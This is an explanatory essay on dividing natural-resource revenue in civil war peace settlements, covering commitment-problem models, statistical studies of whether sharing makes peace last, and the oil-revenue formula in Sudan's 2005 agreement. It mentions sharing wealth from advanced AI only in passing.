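# Wealth-sharing in peace settlements and resource revenue deals, and what it implies for sharing AI wealth

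## Why splitting resource money might end a war, and why the promise may not be believed

Governments and rebels have often tried to end civil wars by agreeing to divide the income from oil, gas or minerals. In 2005 Sudan's government and southern rebels signed a peace agreement that ended a war begun in 1983 and entitled the south to half the revenue from oil wells on southern land. Both sides now had an income to lose if fighting resumed. But the southerners had to trust that they were getting the agreed share, and Ross, Lujala and Rustad (2012), in *Horizontal inequality, decentralizing the distribution of natural resource revenues, and peace*, noted lasting suspicions that the sums allocated to the south did not follow the formula.

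A promise of money might stop a war, but the other side may not believe it if the promise could later be easy to break. People who propose to share the wealth from advanced artificial intelligence face a similar problem, and past peace settlements show how such promises have fared.

### The terms

Most of the money at stake is rent. Achim Wennmann (2012), in *Sharing natural resource wealth during war-to-peace transitions*, defines rent as the revenue left over after all costs, including a normal profit for the producer. If a barrel of oil sells for 70 dollars and costs 25 dollars to find, pump and ship, including the company's normal profit, the rent is 45 dollars. The company would produce the barrel without that 45 dollars, so the state and its rivals can dispute who gets it without stopping production.

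Wealth-sharing is an agreed rule for dividing income from natural resources, or control over them, between the parties to a conflict. Economic power-sharing is the wider category, in which former enemies share power over how the state raises and spends money in general. Christine Bell's *Economic Power-sharing, Conflict Resolution and Development in Peace Negotiations and Agreements* (2018) treats the two terms as largely synonymous, but the distinction is useful because economic power-sharing can also cover institutions unrelated to natural resources, such as the board of a central bank.

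Some deals give a group a revenue right, a claim to a share of the money. Others add a control right, a say in running the resource, the company or the accounts. A common revenue right is derivation, under which a region receives a fixed share of the revenue produced on its territory. Each oil-producing state in Nigeria, for example, receives 13 percent. Deals are usually judged by conflict recurrence, the return of organised fighting after a period of peace.

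Bell reviewed the peace agreements of 1990 to 2016 and found five main forms of economic power-sharing.

| Form | What the former enemies share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint economic bodies | Posts in ministries, state companies and central banks | Liberia's 2003 agreement listed which group would get which ministries and public corporations |
| Fiscal devolution | Taxing and spending powers, or funds, that pass from the centre to a region | The 1997 agreement on the Chittagong Hill Tracts in Bangladesh set out how the centre would pass funds to the region |
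| Rules for a particular resource | Income from oil, diamonds or other minerals, or their management | Sudan's 2005 agreement had long annexes on natural resources |
| Indirect transfers | Payments to former fighters, land reform, reparations, reconstruction money | Guatemala's settlement included land reform |
| Joint management after secession | Rivers, forests, mineral deposits and trade that cross the new border | Sudan and South Sudan created a joint ministerial committee on trade in 2012 |

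Negotiators often combine these forms, and economic power-sharing most commonly comes with some transfer of political power to a region. Bell stresses that the parties reach such terms through hard bargaining over how to stop fighting, and that good economic management is a secondary concern at best. Distrust also shapes the details of these terms. For example, the 1995 Dayton agreement required the International Monetary Fund to appoint the first governor of Bosnia's central bank, who could not be a citizen of Bosnia or any neighbouring state.

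### How resources feed a war

Resource income gives groups a reason to fight, because whoever holds the capital, or breaks away with an oil-producing province, collects the revenue for as long as the oil lasts. Wennmann adds that governments living on this revenue depend little on taxpayers and so tend to have weak ties to the population, which makes the state both more valuable to capture and easier to challenge.

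Resources also pay for the fighting, especially lootable resources such as river diamonds, which an armed group can extract, steal or tax without large investment. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (James Fearon, 2004) compared 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter of them lasted two years or less, and a quarter lasted at least 12 years. Wars in which the rebels got major funding from contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca tended to last longer.

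Regional grievances over resource revenue can also contribute to conflict. In Niger, mineral revenue goes to the capital and little of it returns to the mining areas, which are ancestral land of the nomadic Tuareg. Ross and colleagues list ten violent separatist movements in regions with significant resource wealth, among them Biafra in Nigeria, Katanga in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Aceh in Indonesia. They do not claim that resources alone caused any of the ten, but in each case separatists appeared to believe that resource revenue would make independence more profitable or less costly. A region need not be poor to have a grievance. A discovery can raise expectations faster than incomes, and Santa Cruz, one of the wealthiest parts of Bolivia, sought more autonomy because it was reluctant to share its gas revenue with poorer areas.

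The general link between raw materials and war is probably weaker than its fame suggests. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler reported that countries with a higher share of national income from primary commodity exports were more prone to civil war, and the finding got a lot of attention from policy makers. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon showed that the result is quite fragile even in Collier and Hoeffler's own data. It seems safer to ask where the resource lies, who lives there and who can sell it than to measure how much a country exports.

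### Why a bargain should exist

If two sides are fighting over money, they ought to be able to settle the war by dividing it. Wennmann points out that negotiators can count and divide mines and markets, but not identities. The theoretical case comes from work on wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things and both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly the result it would bring. In his example, two parties are dividing 100 dollars, and either can pay 20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so every split between 31–69 and 69–31 leaves both better off than war.

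The same arithmetic applies to a civil war over a resource. Suppose the rent is 100 a year, the rebels would win it with probability 0.4, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10 a year. Fighting is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 a year to the rebels and 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the government. The rebels will accept any share above 30, and the government will agree to any rebel share below 50, since that leaves it more than 50. The width of this range, 20, is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

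Disagreement about the odds can eliminate the range. If the rebels believed that their chance was 0.7, they would demand 60, the government would still insist on 50, and the two demands would exceed the 100 available. Fearon argues that such disagreements can persist because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. This is a plausible explanation for the first months of a war, but it explains the fifteenth year poorly. As Fearon points out in the 2004 article, both armies by then know each other's tactics, resources and determination well, so something else must keep them from dividing the money.

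### Why the rebels may fight anyway

Peace settlements usually ask rebels to disarm. Suppose these rebels disarm after one year, and their chance of winning a renewed war then falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Their expected gain from fighting would be 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so the government would no longer have to pay them anything to keep the peace. The rebels can work this out before they sign.

If the rebels' discount factor is 0.9, 100 next year is worth 90 to them today. Fighting now, while they are still strong, is worth a steady 30 a year, which has a present value of 30 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 300. If they sign, they get at most the entire rent of 100 in the first year and nothing after that, so they fight.

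A fair split still exists. A permanent payment of 40 a year would be worth 400 to the rebels and leave the government with 600, while war would give the rebels 300 and the government 500. Both would take that deal if the government could bind itself to keep paying. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal fails because one side will later gain the power and the motive to break it, and both sides already know this. That can happen even if neither side is mistaken, hateful or dishonest today.

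The example assumes that the government pays nothing as soon as it can, which may be too harsh. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) offers a way to check, by working out the most that a strengthening side could credibly offer. That side can hand over everything now, but later it can hand over only what is left after keeping as much as it could get by fighting, since it would never settle for less. After disarmament the government could secure 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 a year by force, so the most it can credibly promise is 20 a year. From the second year onward that is worth 200, or 180 in today's terms. Adding the whole rent of the first year brings the total to 280, which is still short of 300.

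Powell's general condition is that bargaining must break down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace creates. Here, what the government could get by fighting rises from 500 to 800, so the shift is 0.9 × 800 − 500 = 220. The surplus is the total value of the rent, 1,000, minus the 500 and 300 that the two sides could get by fighting, which leaves 200. Since 220 exceeds 200, no credible deal exists.

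The margin is thin, so small changes in the terms matter. If disarmament left the rebels with a chance of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the most generous credible offer would rise to 370 and peace would become possible. Peace would not be guaranteed, because a government that dictated the terms would then pay only 10 a year after the first year, making the package worth 190. This is why Powell's emphasis on *large and rapid* shifts is useful. He worries that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label for any failed deal, and this condition gives the term a more specific meaning.

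Power can shift for reasons other than disarmament. In Fearon's 2004 model, rebels get their chance when a government is temporarily weak, say after an economic crash, a coup or the loss of foreign aid. The government would like to offer the region autonomy, but the rebels expect it to take the autonomy back once it recovers, so they fight on, sometimes for many years and with only a slim hope of winning. Income from resources makes a settlement even harder to reach. In the example above, if smuggled diamonds covered the rebels' whole cost of the war, fighting would be worth 400 to them instead of 300, and even the permanent 40 a year would no longer tempt them.

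This problem is smaller in wars between states, because both sides still have armies after the treaty. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. In *Committing to Peace* (2001), Walter writes that the hardest step is persuading fighters to give up their armies and the territory they hold, because they then lose the means to enforce the rest of the treaty, including any formula for sharing revenue.

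Money may also be the smaller part of what the weaker side stands to lose. Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, model a power-sharing deal in which one side eventually seizes full control and can then kill, jail or otherwise eliminate the other. Its motive is prudence. A defeated group that could profitably rebel again cannot promise not to, so the winner has reason to finish it off, and everyone foresees this. The two sides will try power-sharing only if

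2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ)

where c is each side's cost of fighting for one period, p is the chance that a period of fighting ends in stalemate, d is the harm per period of being the eliminated side, k is the winner's cost of eliminating the loser, and δ is the discount factor. When d is large enough the condition cannot hold, and raising the rebels' share of the oil does nothing about d. The model is stark: Fearon and Laitin simply assume that power-sharing collapses at once, and this assumption does much of the work. They also find a way out. If eliminating the loser costs too much, for instance because the rebels could slip back into mountains full of sympathisers, the winner prefers to keep paying, and sharing can last.

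### When no percentage works

The argument so far assumes that a good split exists but is hard to sustain. *Resource Concentration and Civil Wars* (Morelli and Rohner, 2014) describes a worse situation. Even if the rent can be divided without friction, both sides know the odds, and the government can keep to whatever share it announces, peace can still fail because the two sides threaten different kinds of war.

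Suppose one group runs a country's government and another lives mainly in a distant province. The government could threaten a war for the centre, using its whole army to subdue the other group and take all the rent. The provincial group could threaten a war of secession, fighting a guerrilla campaign on home ground for the local resources alone. The provincial group is much better at fighting a war of secession than a war for the centre.

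Suppose all the oil lies in the province and the rent is again 100. The province would win a war of secession with probability 0.6 at a cost of 10, so it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting. The government would win a war for the centre with probability 0.68, also at a cost of 10, so it can expect 58. A deal that kept both peaceful would have to give them at least 50 and 58, a total of 108, which is more than the 100 available.

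This is consistent with Fearon's result that the losses from war always leave room for a bargain. In any single war, the two expected payoffs add up to less than 100. A war of secession would give the province 50 and the government 30, and a war for the centre would give the government 58 and the province 22. A bargain can still be out of reach, even though neither side is too optimistic, because each compares the peace offer with the war it would choose, and only one of those wars can happen.

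Suppose each side starts its preferred war, and either kind is equally likely to develop. The province can then expect 36 and the government 44, so a split of 45 to 55 would be better than war for both. But under that split, the province would gain by seceding if the government did nothing, and the government would gain by attacking if the province did nothing. Morelli and Rohner present this as a new type of bargaining failure, separate from commitment problems. Under Powell's broader definition, it seems to be a commitment problem, since both sides would make a binding agreement to give up their preferred wars if they could. A peace negotiator cannot solve this problem by adjusting the percentage.

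A deal fails exactly when the province's chance of winning a war of secession, multiplied by its share of the country's resources, exceeds its chance of winning a war for the centre plus the combined cost of war as a fraction of total rent. With the figures above, 0.6 × 1 is greater than 0.32 + 0.2. The main cause is the location of the oil. If only half of it lay in the province, the threat of secession would be worth 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, and the two demands would come to 78, well below the total rent of 100. In this example, a deal fails once the province holds more than about 87 percent of the oil. The danger also grows when war destroys little, the minority is concentrated in its region, or the region is far from the capital.

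Morelli and Rohner tested the idea on 157 countries from 1960 to 2008, and on 1,120 ethnic groups over nearly the same period. Civil wars started more often where oil was spread unevenly between groups, and the pattern came from oil under the homelands of groups outside the government. Oil under the rulers' homelands did not have this effect, which counts against the simpler view that any big oilfield makes war more likely. They measured each group's oil wealth as its share of the country's total oil and gas field area, a rough proxy for revenue.

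### What might make the promise believable

The most direct remedy is to let the weaker side keep its weapons. Fearon remarks in a footnote that it is not clear why a settlement has to include disarmament, and asks why rebels could not keep their guns and agree not to use them. In the first example, rebels who received the whole rent in year one would need to keep about a 0.32 chance of winning for the rest of the deal to be worth signing, so they could give up only a little of their strength. The drawback is that the state would then contain a second army. Wennmann writes that one purpose of wealth-sharing is to leave no party able to impose itself by force, which is hard to reconcile with rebels relying on their guns to collect their share.

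Control rights can also make the government's promise more credible. A region with only a right to revenue depends on a monthly transfer, and the government can break the deal by withholding it. If the region taxes the oil companies or runs the wells, the government has to take visible and probably violent action to get the money back. Ross and colleagues favour central collection on economic grounds, since local administrations in war-torn areas are weak and oil prices swing sharply, but accept that separatists who distrust the national government may need taxing rights or a direct transfer that bypasses the national budget. Control rights vary in strength, and a minority seat on a board gives a region little control because the government can outvote it.

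A third-party guarantor, meaning an outside state or body that monitors a deal or punishes those who break it, can also back the promise. Walter reports that negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed otherwise. This contrast may overstate the effect of guarantees, because outside powers may volunteer mainly for wars that are already close to ending. Walter adds in a later book that fighters also want guaranteed places in the first postwar government. In the example, a government that stops paying 40 a year saves 40 a year, so it must lose more than that from the guarantor's punishment. The guarantor must also still be willing to punish it a decade after the signing, when other crises have the guarantor's attention.

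Finally, the government can pay in advance. A lump sum of more than 300 at signing would leave the rebels better off than war, and anything under 500 would leave the government better off too, since it would keep all the rent afterwards. That is three to five years of rent, so the government would have to borrow against future production or find a donor. Bell warns that giving armed groups economic power can strengthen them for another round of fighting and can teach other groups that violence earns a share. The rebels also have a commitment problem, since if they are paid before they disarm, they can keep both the money and the guns. Paying in instalments as the rebels hand over their weapons would limit that risk, but the government would then owe the last instalments to people who can no longer threaten it.

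## What studies of many civil wars found

Since 2003, several research teams have compared many civil wars to see whether peace lasts longer when former enemies share wealth. Most found no clear benefit from sharing wealth by itself, though peace has tended to last longer when an agreement shares several kinds of power at once. Wealth-sharing may be fairly rare, but published counts of how often agreements mention natural resources range from about one in seven to more than half.

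### How often agreements mention resources

*How Do Peace Agreements Treat Natural Resources?* (Blundell and Harwell, 2016) used a United Nations database of 805 agreements from 1945 to 2015 and found that only 120, or 15 percent, dealt with natural resources. *Stepping Stones to Peace?* (Mason, Sguaitamatti and Ramírez Gröbli, 2016) found references to resources in 51 of 94 agreements, or 54 percent.

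Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. The United Nations database includes ceasefires, decolonisation agreements and treaties between states. Mason and colleagues started from a list of agreements signed in armed conflicts between 1989 and 2004, added three later ones, and left out those that only settled procedure, such as who would meet and where. Leaving out procedural agreements raises the percentage, because negotiators tend to save economic questions for the main settlement. Bell found 65 percent of economic power-sharing provisions in framework agreements, which try to resolve the central issues of a conflict, and only 2 percent in ceasefires.

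The 51 agreements counted by Mason and colleagues include 22 that mention resources without giving any clear instructions, which leaves 29 of 94 (31 percent) with specific terms. Blundell and Harwell report that 10 of a separate set of 34 comprehensive peace accords (29 percent) addressed resource management. So about three in ten substantial settlements seem to contain concrete terms on resources.

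Revenue-sharing terms are rarer. Mason and colleagues found them in 12 of their 94 agreements. Land was by far the most common subject, covered in 39 agreements, while only four covered oil, gas, uranium or other energy. Any general finding about oil-sharing deals is therefore based on only a few cases.

The text of an agreement may also not show what the parties actually shared. Liberia's 2003 agreement did not mention diamonds or timber, although both had helped to pay for the war, but it gave one rebel group the ministry for land and mines and the forestry authority. Dawes (2016), in *Considerations for determining when to include natural resources in peace agreements*, argues that detailed terms on a resource are less likely when a party has an economic interest in it. In Liberia the parties expected to profit from the transitional government and would have resisted rules that limited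 their takings. Some deals never appear in a peace agreement. Blundell and Harwell describe how Myanmar's government offered armed groups resource businesses in the border areas in exchange for giving up their political aims.

### Does sharing make peace last?

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003), an influential early test, covers the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It records whether each settlement shared or divided political, territorial, military and economic power. It then uses survival analysis, a method from medical research, to compare how long peace lasted under different settlements. A settlement that was still holding when the study ended counts as having lasted at least that long.

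Peace was more likely to endure when a settlement shared more of the four kinds of power. Hartzell and Hoddie think this is because each extra kind gives former enemies another reason to feel safe. But the number of kinds shared can predict peace even if one of them contributes nothing, and Bell reports that Hartzell and Hoddie found no evidence that economic power-sharing alone made peace last longer. The correlation may also overstate the benefit of sharing all four, since enemies who could agree to do so were probably more ready for peace already.

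Mattes and Savun reached the same result on the economic part in 2009, according to Bell. They used a different measure, asking whether a settlement redistributed resources to the disadvantaged group and whether its text set out specific policies for doing so. Hartzell returned to the subject in *Economic Power Sharing: Potentially Potent… but Likely Limited* (Hartzell 2019), a chapter on relations between ethnic groups after civil war.

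Binningsbø and Rustad's *Sharing the Wealth* (2012) is the most direct test of wealth-sharing. They criticised earlier work for defining wealth-sharing loosely and examining only some of the countries that had come out of a war. Their own data covered more periods of peace and three kinds of policy: redistributing resource wealth, sharing decisions over resources, and land reform. Countries were more likely to adopt these policies after wars that involved natural resources, but Binningsbø and Rustad did not find that the policies made peace after those wars more stable.

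Such policies are uncommon even after resource wars. Mason and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the same pair, from 2008, on countries where resources had played a role in a conflict between 1946 and 2006. Fewer than a quarter of these countries implemented any kind of resource management afterwards.

The two researchers also studied which wars tend to restart. Their data, which they describe in *The natural resource conflict dataset* (Rustad and Binningsbø 2012), cover 285 episodes of fighting in 101 countries between 1946 and 2006. They looked for three links between resources and each conflict:

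- **Distribution:** a group fought over its share of a resource or the revenue, as in the Niger Delta. Disputes over land also count, such as the one behind El Salvador's civil war.
- **Financing:** rebels paid for the war with a resource, such as diamonds in Sierra Leone or cashew nuts in Senegal.
- **Aggravation:** resources made a conflict worse in some other way, as when mining damaged the water supply in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea.

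*A Price Worth Fighting For?* (Rustad and Binningsbø 2012) estimated the risk that fighting would resume, letting that risk vary with how long peace had lasted. Conflicts with any of the three links were more likely to restart than conflicts with none. In a model with all three links, only distribution remained statistically significant.

This suggests that disputes over shares are especially hard to settle for good. It is not evidence that a better formula would settle them, because these disputes may occur alongside other long-standing grievances. A few conflicts that keep restarting could also carry a lot of weight in the results, because Rustad and Binningsbø counted each episode separately and generally gave later episodes the same labels as earlier ones. In Liberia, for example, they assumed that timber and diamonds, which had financed the war of 1989–95, also mattered in 2000–03.

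The kind of resource may matter too. Le Billon (2009), in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, examined 26 conflicts between 1989 and 2006 in which outsiders or the parties tried to end the fighting by acting on resources. The attempts included 14 revenue-sharing deals, 7 sets of United Nations sanctions and 17 foreign military interventions. These add up to 38, but Le Billon gives a total of 45, so the exact proportions are uncertain. For each attempt, Le Billon checked whether the parties carried it out and whether there was peace after one year and after five.

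About half of the sharing deals that the parties carried out were followed by peace within a year. The proportion was higher after five years, but sanctions had the better record by then. Results for sharing differed by type of resource:

| Type of resource | How often the parties carried out the deal | Link with stable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal and lootable, such as drug crops | Often | Strong |
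| Legal and lootable, such as river diamonds | Less often | Weaker, and sanctions did better |
| Not lootable, such as offshore oil | Often | Weaker, and both military intervention and sanctions did better |

The good result for drugs comes mostly from ceasefires between Myanmar's government and armed groups that produced and traded them. Le Billon points to the close ties between officials and traffickers in many drug-producing countries. Another plausible reason is that a group already selling drugs does not have to trust the government to send it money, so the commitment problem is smaller. "Peace" here may also mean little more than an armed group being left alone to run its business.

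Every successful deal to share diamonds or other legal lootable resources was part of a broader peace agreement. In Papua New Guinea, for instance, the parties signed theirs after a three-year truce, so the deal can hardly have caused the truce. Deals over resources that rebels could not loot often failed because the government did not respect them or separatists found them unsatisfactory. Le Billon's examples are Chechnya in 1996, Sudan in 1997 and Aceh in 1999.

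These patterns are suggestive at best. There are only fourteen deals across three types of resource, or about five per row, and Le Billon's sample includes only conflicts in which something was tried, so there is no baseline for comparison. Le Billon does not claim that the deals caused the peace that followed. The categories are also hard to apply. Le Billon defines onshore oil as lootable but, when discussing the results, treats Sudan's 1997 deal as one over a non-lootable resource. An earlier version of the research, which Le Billon published with Nicholls in 2007, was less favourable over the long run. Bell summarises it as finding an effect on short-term settlement but not on durable peace.

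Research on decentralisation, the transfer of political and financial powers from the centre to regions, is more encouraging. *Natural-Resource Rents and Internal Conflicts* (Farzanegan, Lessmann and Markwardt, 2013) studied 91 countries from 1984 to 2004, using a commercial rating of each country's risk of civil war, terrorism and civil unrest. Higher oil and gas rents per person were associated with higher risk, but the link was weaker in decentralised countries, especially those that had decentralised political power.

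The sample includes stable, rich countries such as Norway and the United States, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a government gives money to rebels it recently fought. Peaceful countries may also find it easier to decentralise. Farzanegan and colleagues acknowledge that decentralisation can give separatists new institutions and money. Still, the result fits the idea that sharing works better as a long-standing arrangement than as an emergency measure.

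Newer work has not settled the question. *The Role of Land and Natural Resources in Negotiating Peace Agreements* (Ali, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve peace processes and builds a qualitative model of how resources shape conflicts and their resolution. The study can suggest possible causes, but twelve chosen cases cannot show how much sharing wealth changes the odds of peace.

### Corruption, and the groups left out

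A deal that keeps its signatories at peace can still cause harm elsewhere. Haaß and Ottmann (2017), in *Profits from Peace*, asked whether bringing rebels into government increases corruption. They studied 70 periods of peace in 51 countries between 1996 and 2010, covering up to the first five years after each war. They recorded when rebels took and left cabinet posts, rather than relying on what agreements promised.

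They expected corruption to rise for several reasons. A power-sharing cabinet is a small group, and its leader has to pay former rebels well because they could go back to war. Its members may also lose office at the next election, so they have reason to take what they can before then.

The outcome was a World Bank index on which higher scores mean less corruption. Power-sharing lowered a country's score by 0.17, compared with a typical spread of 0.41 between observations in the sample. The standard error was 0.09, so an effect close to zero is hard to rule out. The result also held in models that tried to account for why only some countries adopt power-sharing.

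The effect was larger in countries with more resource income. Haaß and Ottmann's estimates imply almost no effect where resource rents are negligible, a drop of about 0.17 at the sample's average level, and nearly 0.4 at the highest level. A cabinet post can give its holder access to oil revenue, even though the post is not itself a share of that revenue. Few negotiators seem to plan for this, as only 31 of the 116 agreements with economic power-sharing in Bell's data also mention corruption.

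Armed groups left out of a deal can also fight on. Ottmann (2020) studied peace agreements signed in Africa and Asia between 1989 and 2006 in *Peace for our time?*. Deaths in battles between the signatories fell from more than 1,200 in the first month after an agreement to about 200 a month five years later. Deaths in fighting between signatories and outside groups fell much less, from about 800 a month to about 500.

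Fewer people died in fighting with groups outside the deal when rebels had received posts in the national government, and more died when the deal had created structures such as territorial autonomy. Ottmann's explanation is that ministers can use state money directly to pay soldiers and reward supporters, which makes it harder for excluded leaders to recruit. Autonomy gives leaders inside the deal much less money for this.

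Ottmann did not measure revenue shares. A fixed share of oil money paid into a regional budget under strict rules seems closer to autonomy, while a share that a regional leader can spend freely seems closer to a cabinet post. If that is right, the money that leaders can spend freely, which encourages corruption, may also help prevent new rebellions.

### Why a null result is hard to read

Wealth-sharing may not work very well as governments and rebels have practised it. Binningsbø and Rustad suggest that the policies were badly designed and carried out, or that other factors matter more for peace. In a doctoral thesis, Rustad (2012) adds that a policy may address the wrong grievance. People angry about polluted water or police violence will not necessarily calm down because their governor receives more oil money. But wealth-sharing could also have a real benefit that the statistics don't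 show.

One reason is that countries try sharing in the hardest cases. In a hypothetical set of 200 wars, half are over resources. Without sharing, 60 percent of the resource wars and 40 percent of the others would restart, and sharing lowers each rate by ten percentage points. If governments share wealth after 60 of the resource wars and 20 of the others, 36 of those 80 wars restart (45 percent), compared with 56 of the 120 wars without sharing (47 percent). Comparing the two groups would therefore show a benefit of only about two points, although sharing actually lowers the risk by ten.

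Comparing resource wars only with one another would recover the full ten points in this example. Binningsbø and Rustad looked specifically at peace after resource wars and still found no gain, so their result needs another explanation. But resource wars also differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as how bitter they were or how easily the rebels could start fighting again. If governments offer money mainly to the most dangerous rebels, the estimate will still be too low.

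How a war ended can also distort the comparison. In a 1995 study of 91 civil wars, cited by Le Billon, Licklider found that war was more likely to return after a negotiated settlement than after a military victory. Sharing deals usually come out of negotiations, so a study that compares them with all other post-war periods, including those after military victories, will make sharing look worse unless it adjusts for how each war ended.

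The timing of agreements could have a similar effect. PeaceRep, a research programme on peace processes, cites work by Pospisil (2023) suggesting that parties in oil-dependent countries more often reach comprehensive agreements when oil prices are high. If prices later fall, there is less money to share just when the parties are judging whether the deal works. A study that ignored prices could wrongly attribute the resulting problems to the sharing formula.

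Selection can also make sharing look better than it is. Parties that already want peace may be the most willing to write detailed economic terms. And if parties keep profitable resources off the agenda, as Dawes notes, some of the most difficult cases would end up in the group without sharing, which would have the same effect. The published results alone don't show whether selection makes sharing look better or worse overall, but parties tend to adopt sharing after resource wars, which suggests that the estimates are more likely too low than too high.

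A second reason is that many signed deals are not fully carried out. Blundell and Harwell list ten accords with terms on resource management. The parties carried out those terms fully in three cases, partly in one, and minimally or not at all in six. *Environmental Provisions in Formal Peace Agreements*, a systematic review of recent journal articles, also describes such provisions as often vague and poorly implemented. Suppose sharing lowered the risk of war by 20 percentage points, but only where the parties carried it out. If they did so in four cases out of ten, a study of signed agreements would find an average reduction of 8 points.

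Looking only at deals that the parties carried out does not solve this. Renewed fighting can itself stop the payments, as probably happened with the resource terms in Sierra Leone's 1996 accord. The deals that remain are partly those where peace had already held for other reasons, so the estimated effect on peace will be too high. This bias affects Le Billon's figures for successfully implemented deals. Haaß and Ottmann's records of who held office, and when, are better than a list of promises, but they cannot remove the bias completely.

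Small samples also make estimates so imprecise that a useful policy can look useless, though they don't bias the estimates up or down. Suppose that half of 38 settlements share wealth and that sharing reduces the chance of renewed war from 50 to 30 percent. A standard comparison of the two groups would detect this difference only about one time in four. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need around 180 settlements, far more than Hartzell and Hoddie had. With their sample, the comparison would detect a fall from 50 to 10 percent about 85 percent of the time. So, leaving the other problems aside, the null results are decent evidence against a dramatic benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

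This problem is worse because agreements nearly always combine economic power-sharing with political or territorial power-sharing. Bell found only 19 agreements with economic power-sharing but neither of the other two kinds, which leaves few cases for statistically estimating what the economic part contributes.

Finally, researchers mean different things by sharing. Hartzell and Hoddie looked at how a settlement distributed economic resources that the state controls. Binningsbø and Rustad included land reform, which can help poor farmers without giving the rebels' region any oil revenue. Bell lists another definition that covers seats for rebels in state companies and resource commissions. If some of these arrangements help and others do harm, their average effect can be close to zero. Ottmann found opposite results for cabinet posts and territorial autonomy, which shows that this is a realistic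 possibility.

Secret deals also distort the comparison, because a country whose government quietly pays off a rebel commander is recorded as having no sharing. If such payments help to keep the peace, they make the group without sharing look more peaceful and the benefit of open deals look smaller. With yearly records of what the government owed, what it paid and to whom, researchers could check whether missed payments tend to come before or after the fighting.

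## Sudan and South Sudan: half the southern oil, then a shutdown and new wars

Sudan is one of the few cases with at least rough records of what a government paid each year under a wealth-sharing deal. The 2005 agreement lasted its planned six years, and in 2011 the south became a new country. Within a year of independence, South Sudan had shut its oil wells and fought Sudan over an oilfield, and by the end of 2013 it was in a civil war.

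### Dividing the money without settling who owned the oil

When the talks began, southern leaders had already seen the north break a peace agreement. A 1972 agreement had ended an earlier north–south war by giving the south autonomy, but war returned in 1983 when President Jaafar Nimeiri revoked that autonomy.

Oil later gave both sides a reason to negotiate. Sudan began exporting it in 1999, and the government used the income to buy weapons. Wennmann's *Wealth Sharing Beyond 2011* cites research suggesting that the main southern rebel group, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), expected to lose within three or four years unless it could cut off the oil. The government was getting stronger, but it could not reach many oilfields during the war, and the rebels could keep attacking the ones it had. The government also wanted better relations with the United States.

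This was a commitment problem, so the order in which the two sides settled the issues matters. In July 2002 they agreed that the south would vote on independence after a six-year interim period, and in September 2003 that it would keep its own army. They reached a deal on oil only after that.

The hardest question was who owned the oil. The government insisted that the state owned everything under the ground and that only the state could distribute it fairly. The SPLM appealed to the customary land rights of southern communities. Neither side could give way, because owning the oil implied sovereignty over the south. By late 2002 the mediators and their experts thought the two positions could not be reconciled, so they persuaded the parties to negotiate over oil income and management instead. The final agreement explicitly leaves ownership unaddressed and commits the parties to set up a process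 to resolve it, which let each side tell its supporters that it had conceded nothing.

In the bargaining over percentages, the SPLM first asked for 90 percent, to make up for the oil the north had already taken. In September 2003 it proposed 60 percent for the south, 35 for the national government and 5 for the oil-producing regions. The two sides settled on half each. The government could accept this because the split covered only southern wells, and it would keep the income from any wells in the north.

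In return for its half of southern oil revenue, the SPLM dropped its demand for a separate southern oil commission. It accepted a single national commission with better southern representation and agreed to leave existing contracts with oil companies in place. Wennmann reports that a good share of the money mattered more to the SPLM than having its own commission, which is understandable for a movement with almost no other income. But most of the later disputes over the deal came from the control the south gave up.

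Under international pressure, China also agreed to pay for Sudanese oil in money instead of partly in consumer goods, which the two governments could not easily divide. The parties signed the wealth-sharing protocol on 7 January 2004. It became one of the six protocols that made up the Comprehensive Peace Agreement of 9 January 2005.

### What the south got out of 100 dollars

If oil wells in the south brought in 100 dollars of net revenue, at least 2 dollars went to the state that produced the oil. The southern government and the national government in Khartoum split the rest equally, so each got up to 49 dollars.

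The governments split net oil revenue, which was what remained after several deductions. *Fuelling Mistrust* (2009), an investigation by Global Witness, a group that campaigns against corruption in natural resources, lists them. The oil companies recovered their costs and took their own share. Khartoum then deducted a 3 percent management fee, and pipeline fees took another 3 to 8 percent in the two months of 2008 that Global Witness checked. When oil sold for more than a benchmark price, the extra money from exports went into a joint savings account. If the two governments' oil was worth 100 dollars, the pipeline fee was 5 percent and nothing went into savings, 92 dollars remained to be split. The producing state got 1.84 dollars of that and the south got about 45.

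The south could also lose money before the shared revenue was calculated. Northern service companies worked for the oil consortia, and their charges reduced the revenue left to share. Many people believed that these companies had links to the ruling party. Sudan's state oil company, Sudapet, owned part of every producing block and did not share its profits with the south.

The parties had not drawn the border either, and its position determined how they split the oil revenue. Under the formula, Khartoum kept 49 percent of the revenue from southern wells but 98 percent from northern ones. In November 2005 the north claimed the Heglig oilfield. The claim lowered the estimate of the south's oil revenue for that year from 1.2 billion dollars to 700 million, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Natural Resource Management*, part of a University of Notre Dame project that tracks how parties carry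 out peace agreements.

A tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2009 on the boundaries of Abyei, a disputed border district with its own revenue formula, and placed Heglig outside it. Khartoum took this to mean Heglig was northern. Southern leaders replied that the tribunal had ruled on Abyei's boundaries, not the north–south border, and kept their claim to Heglig.

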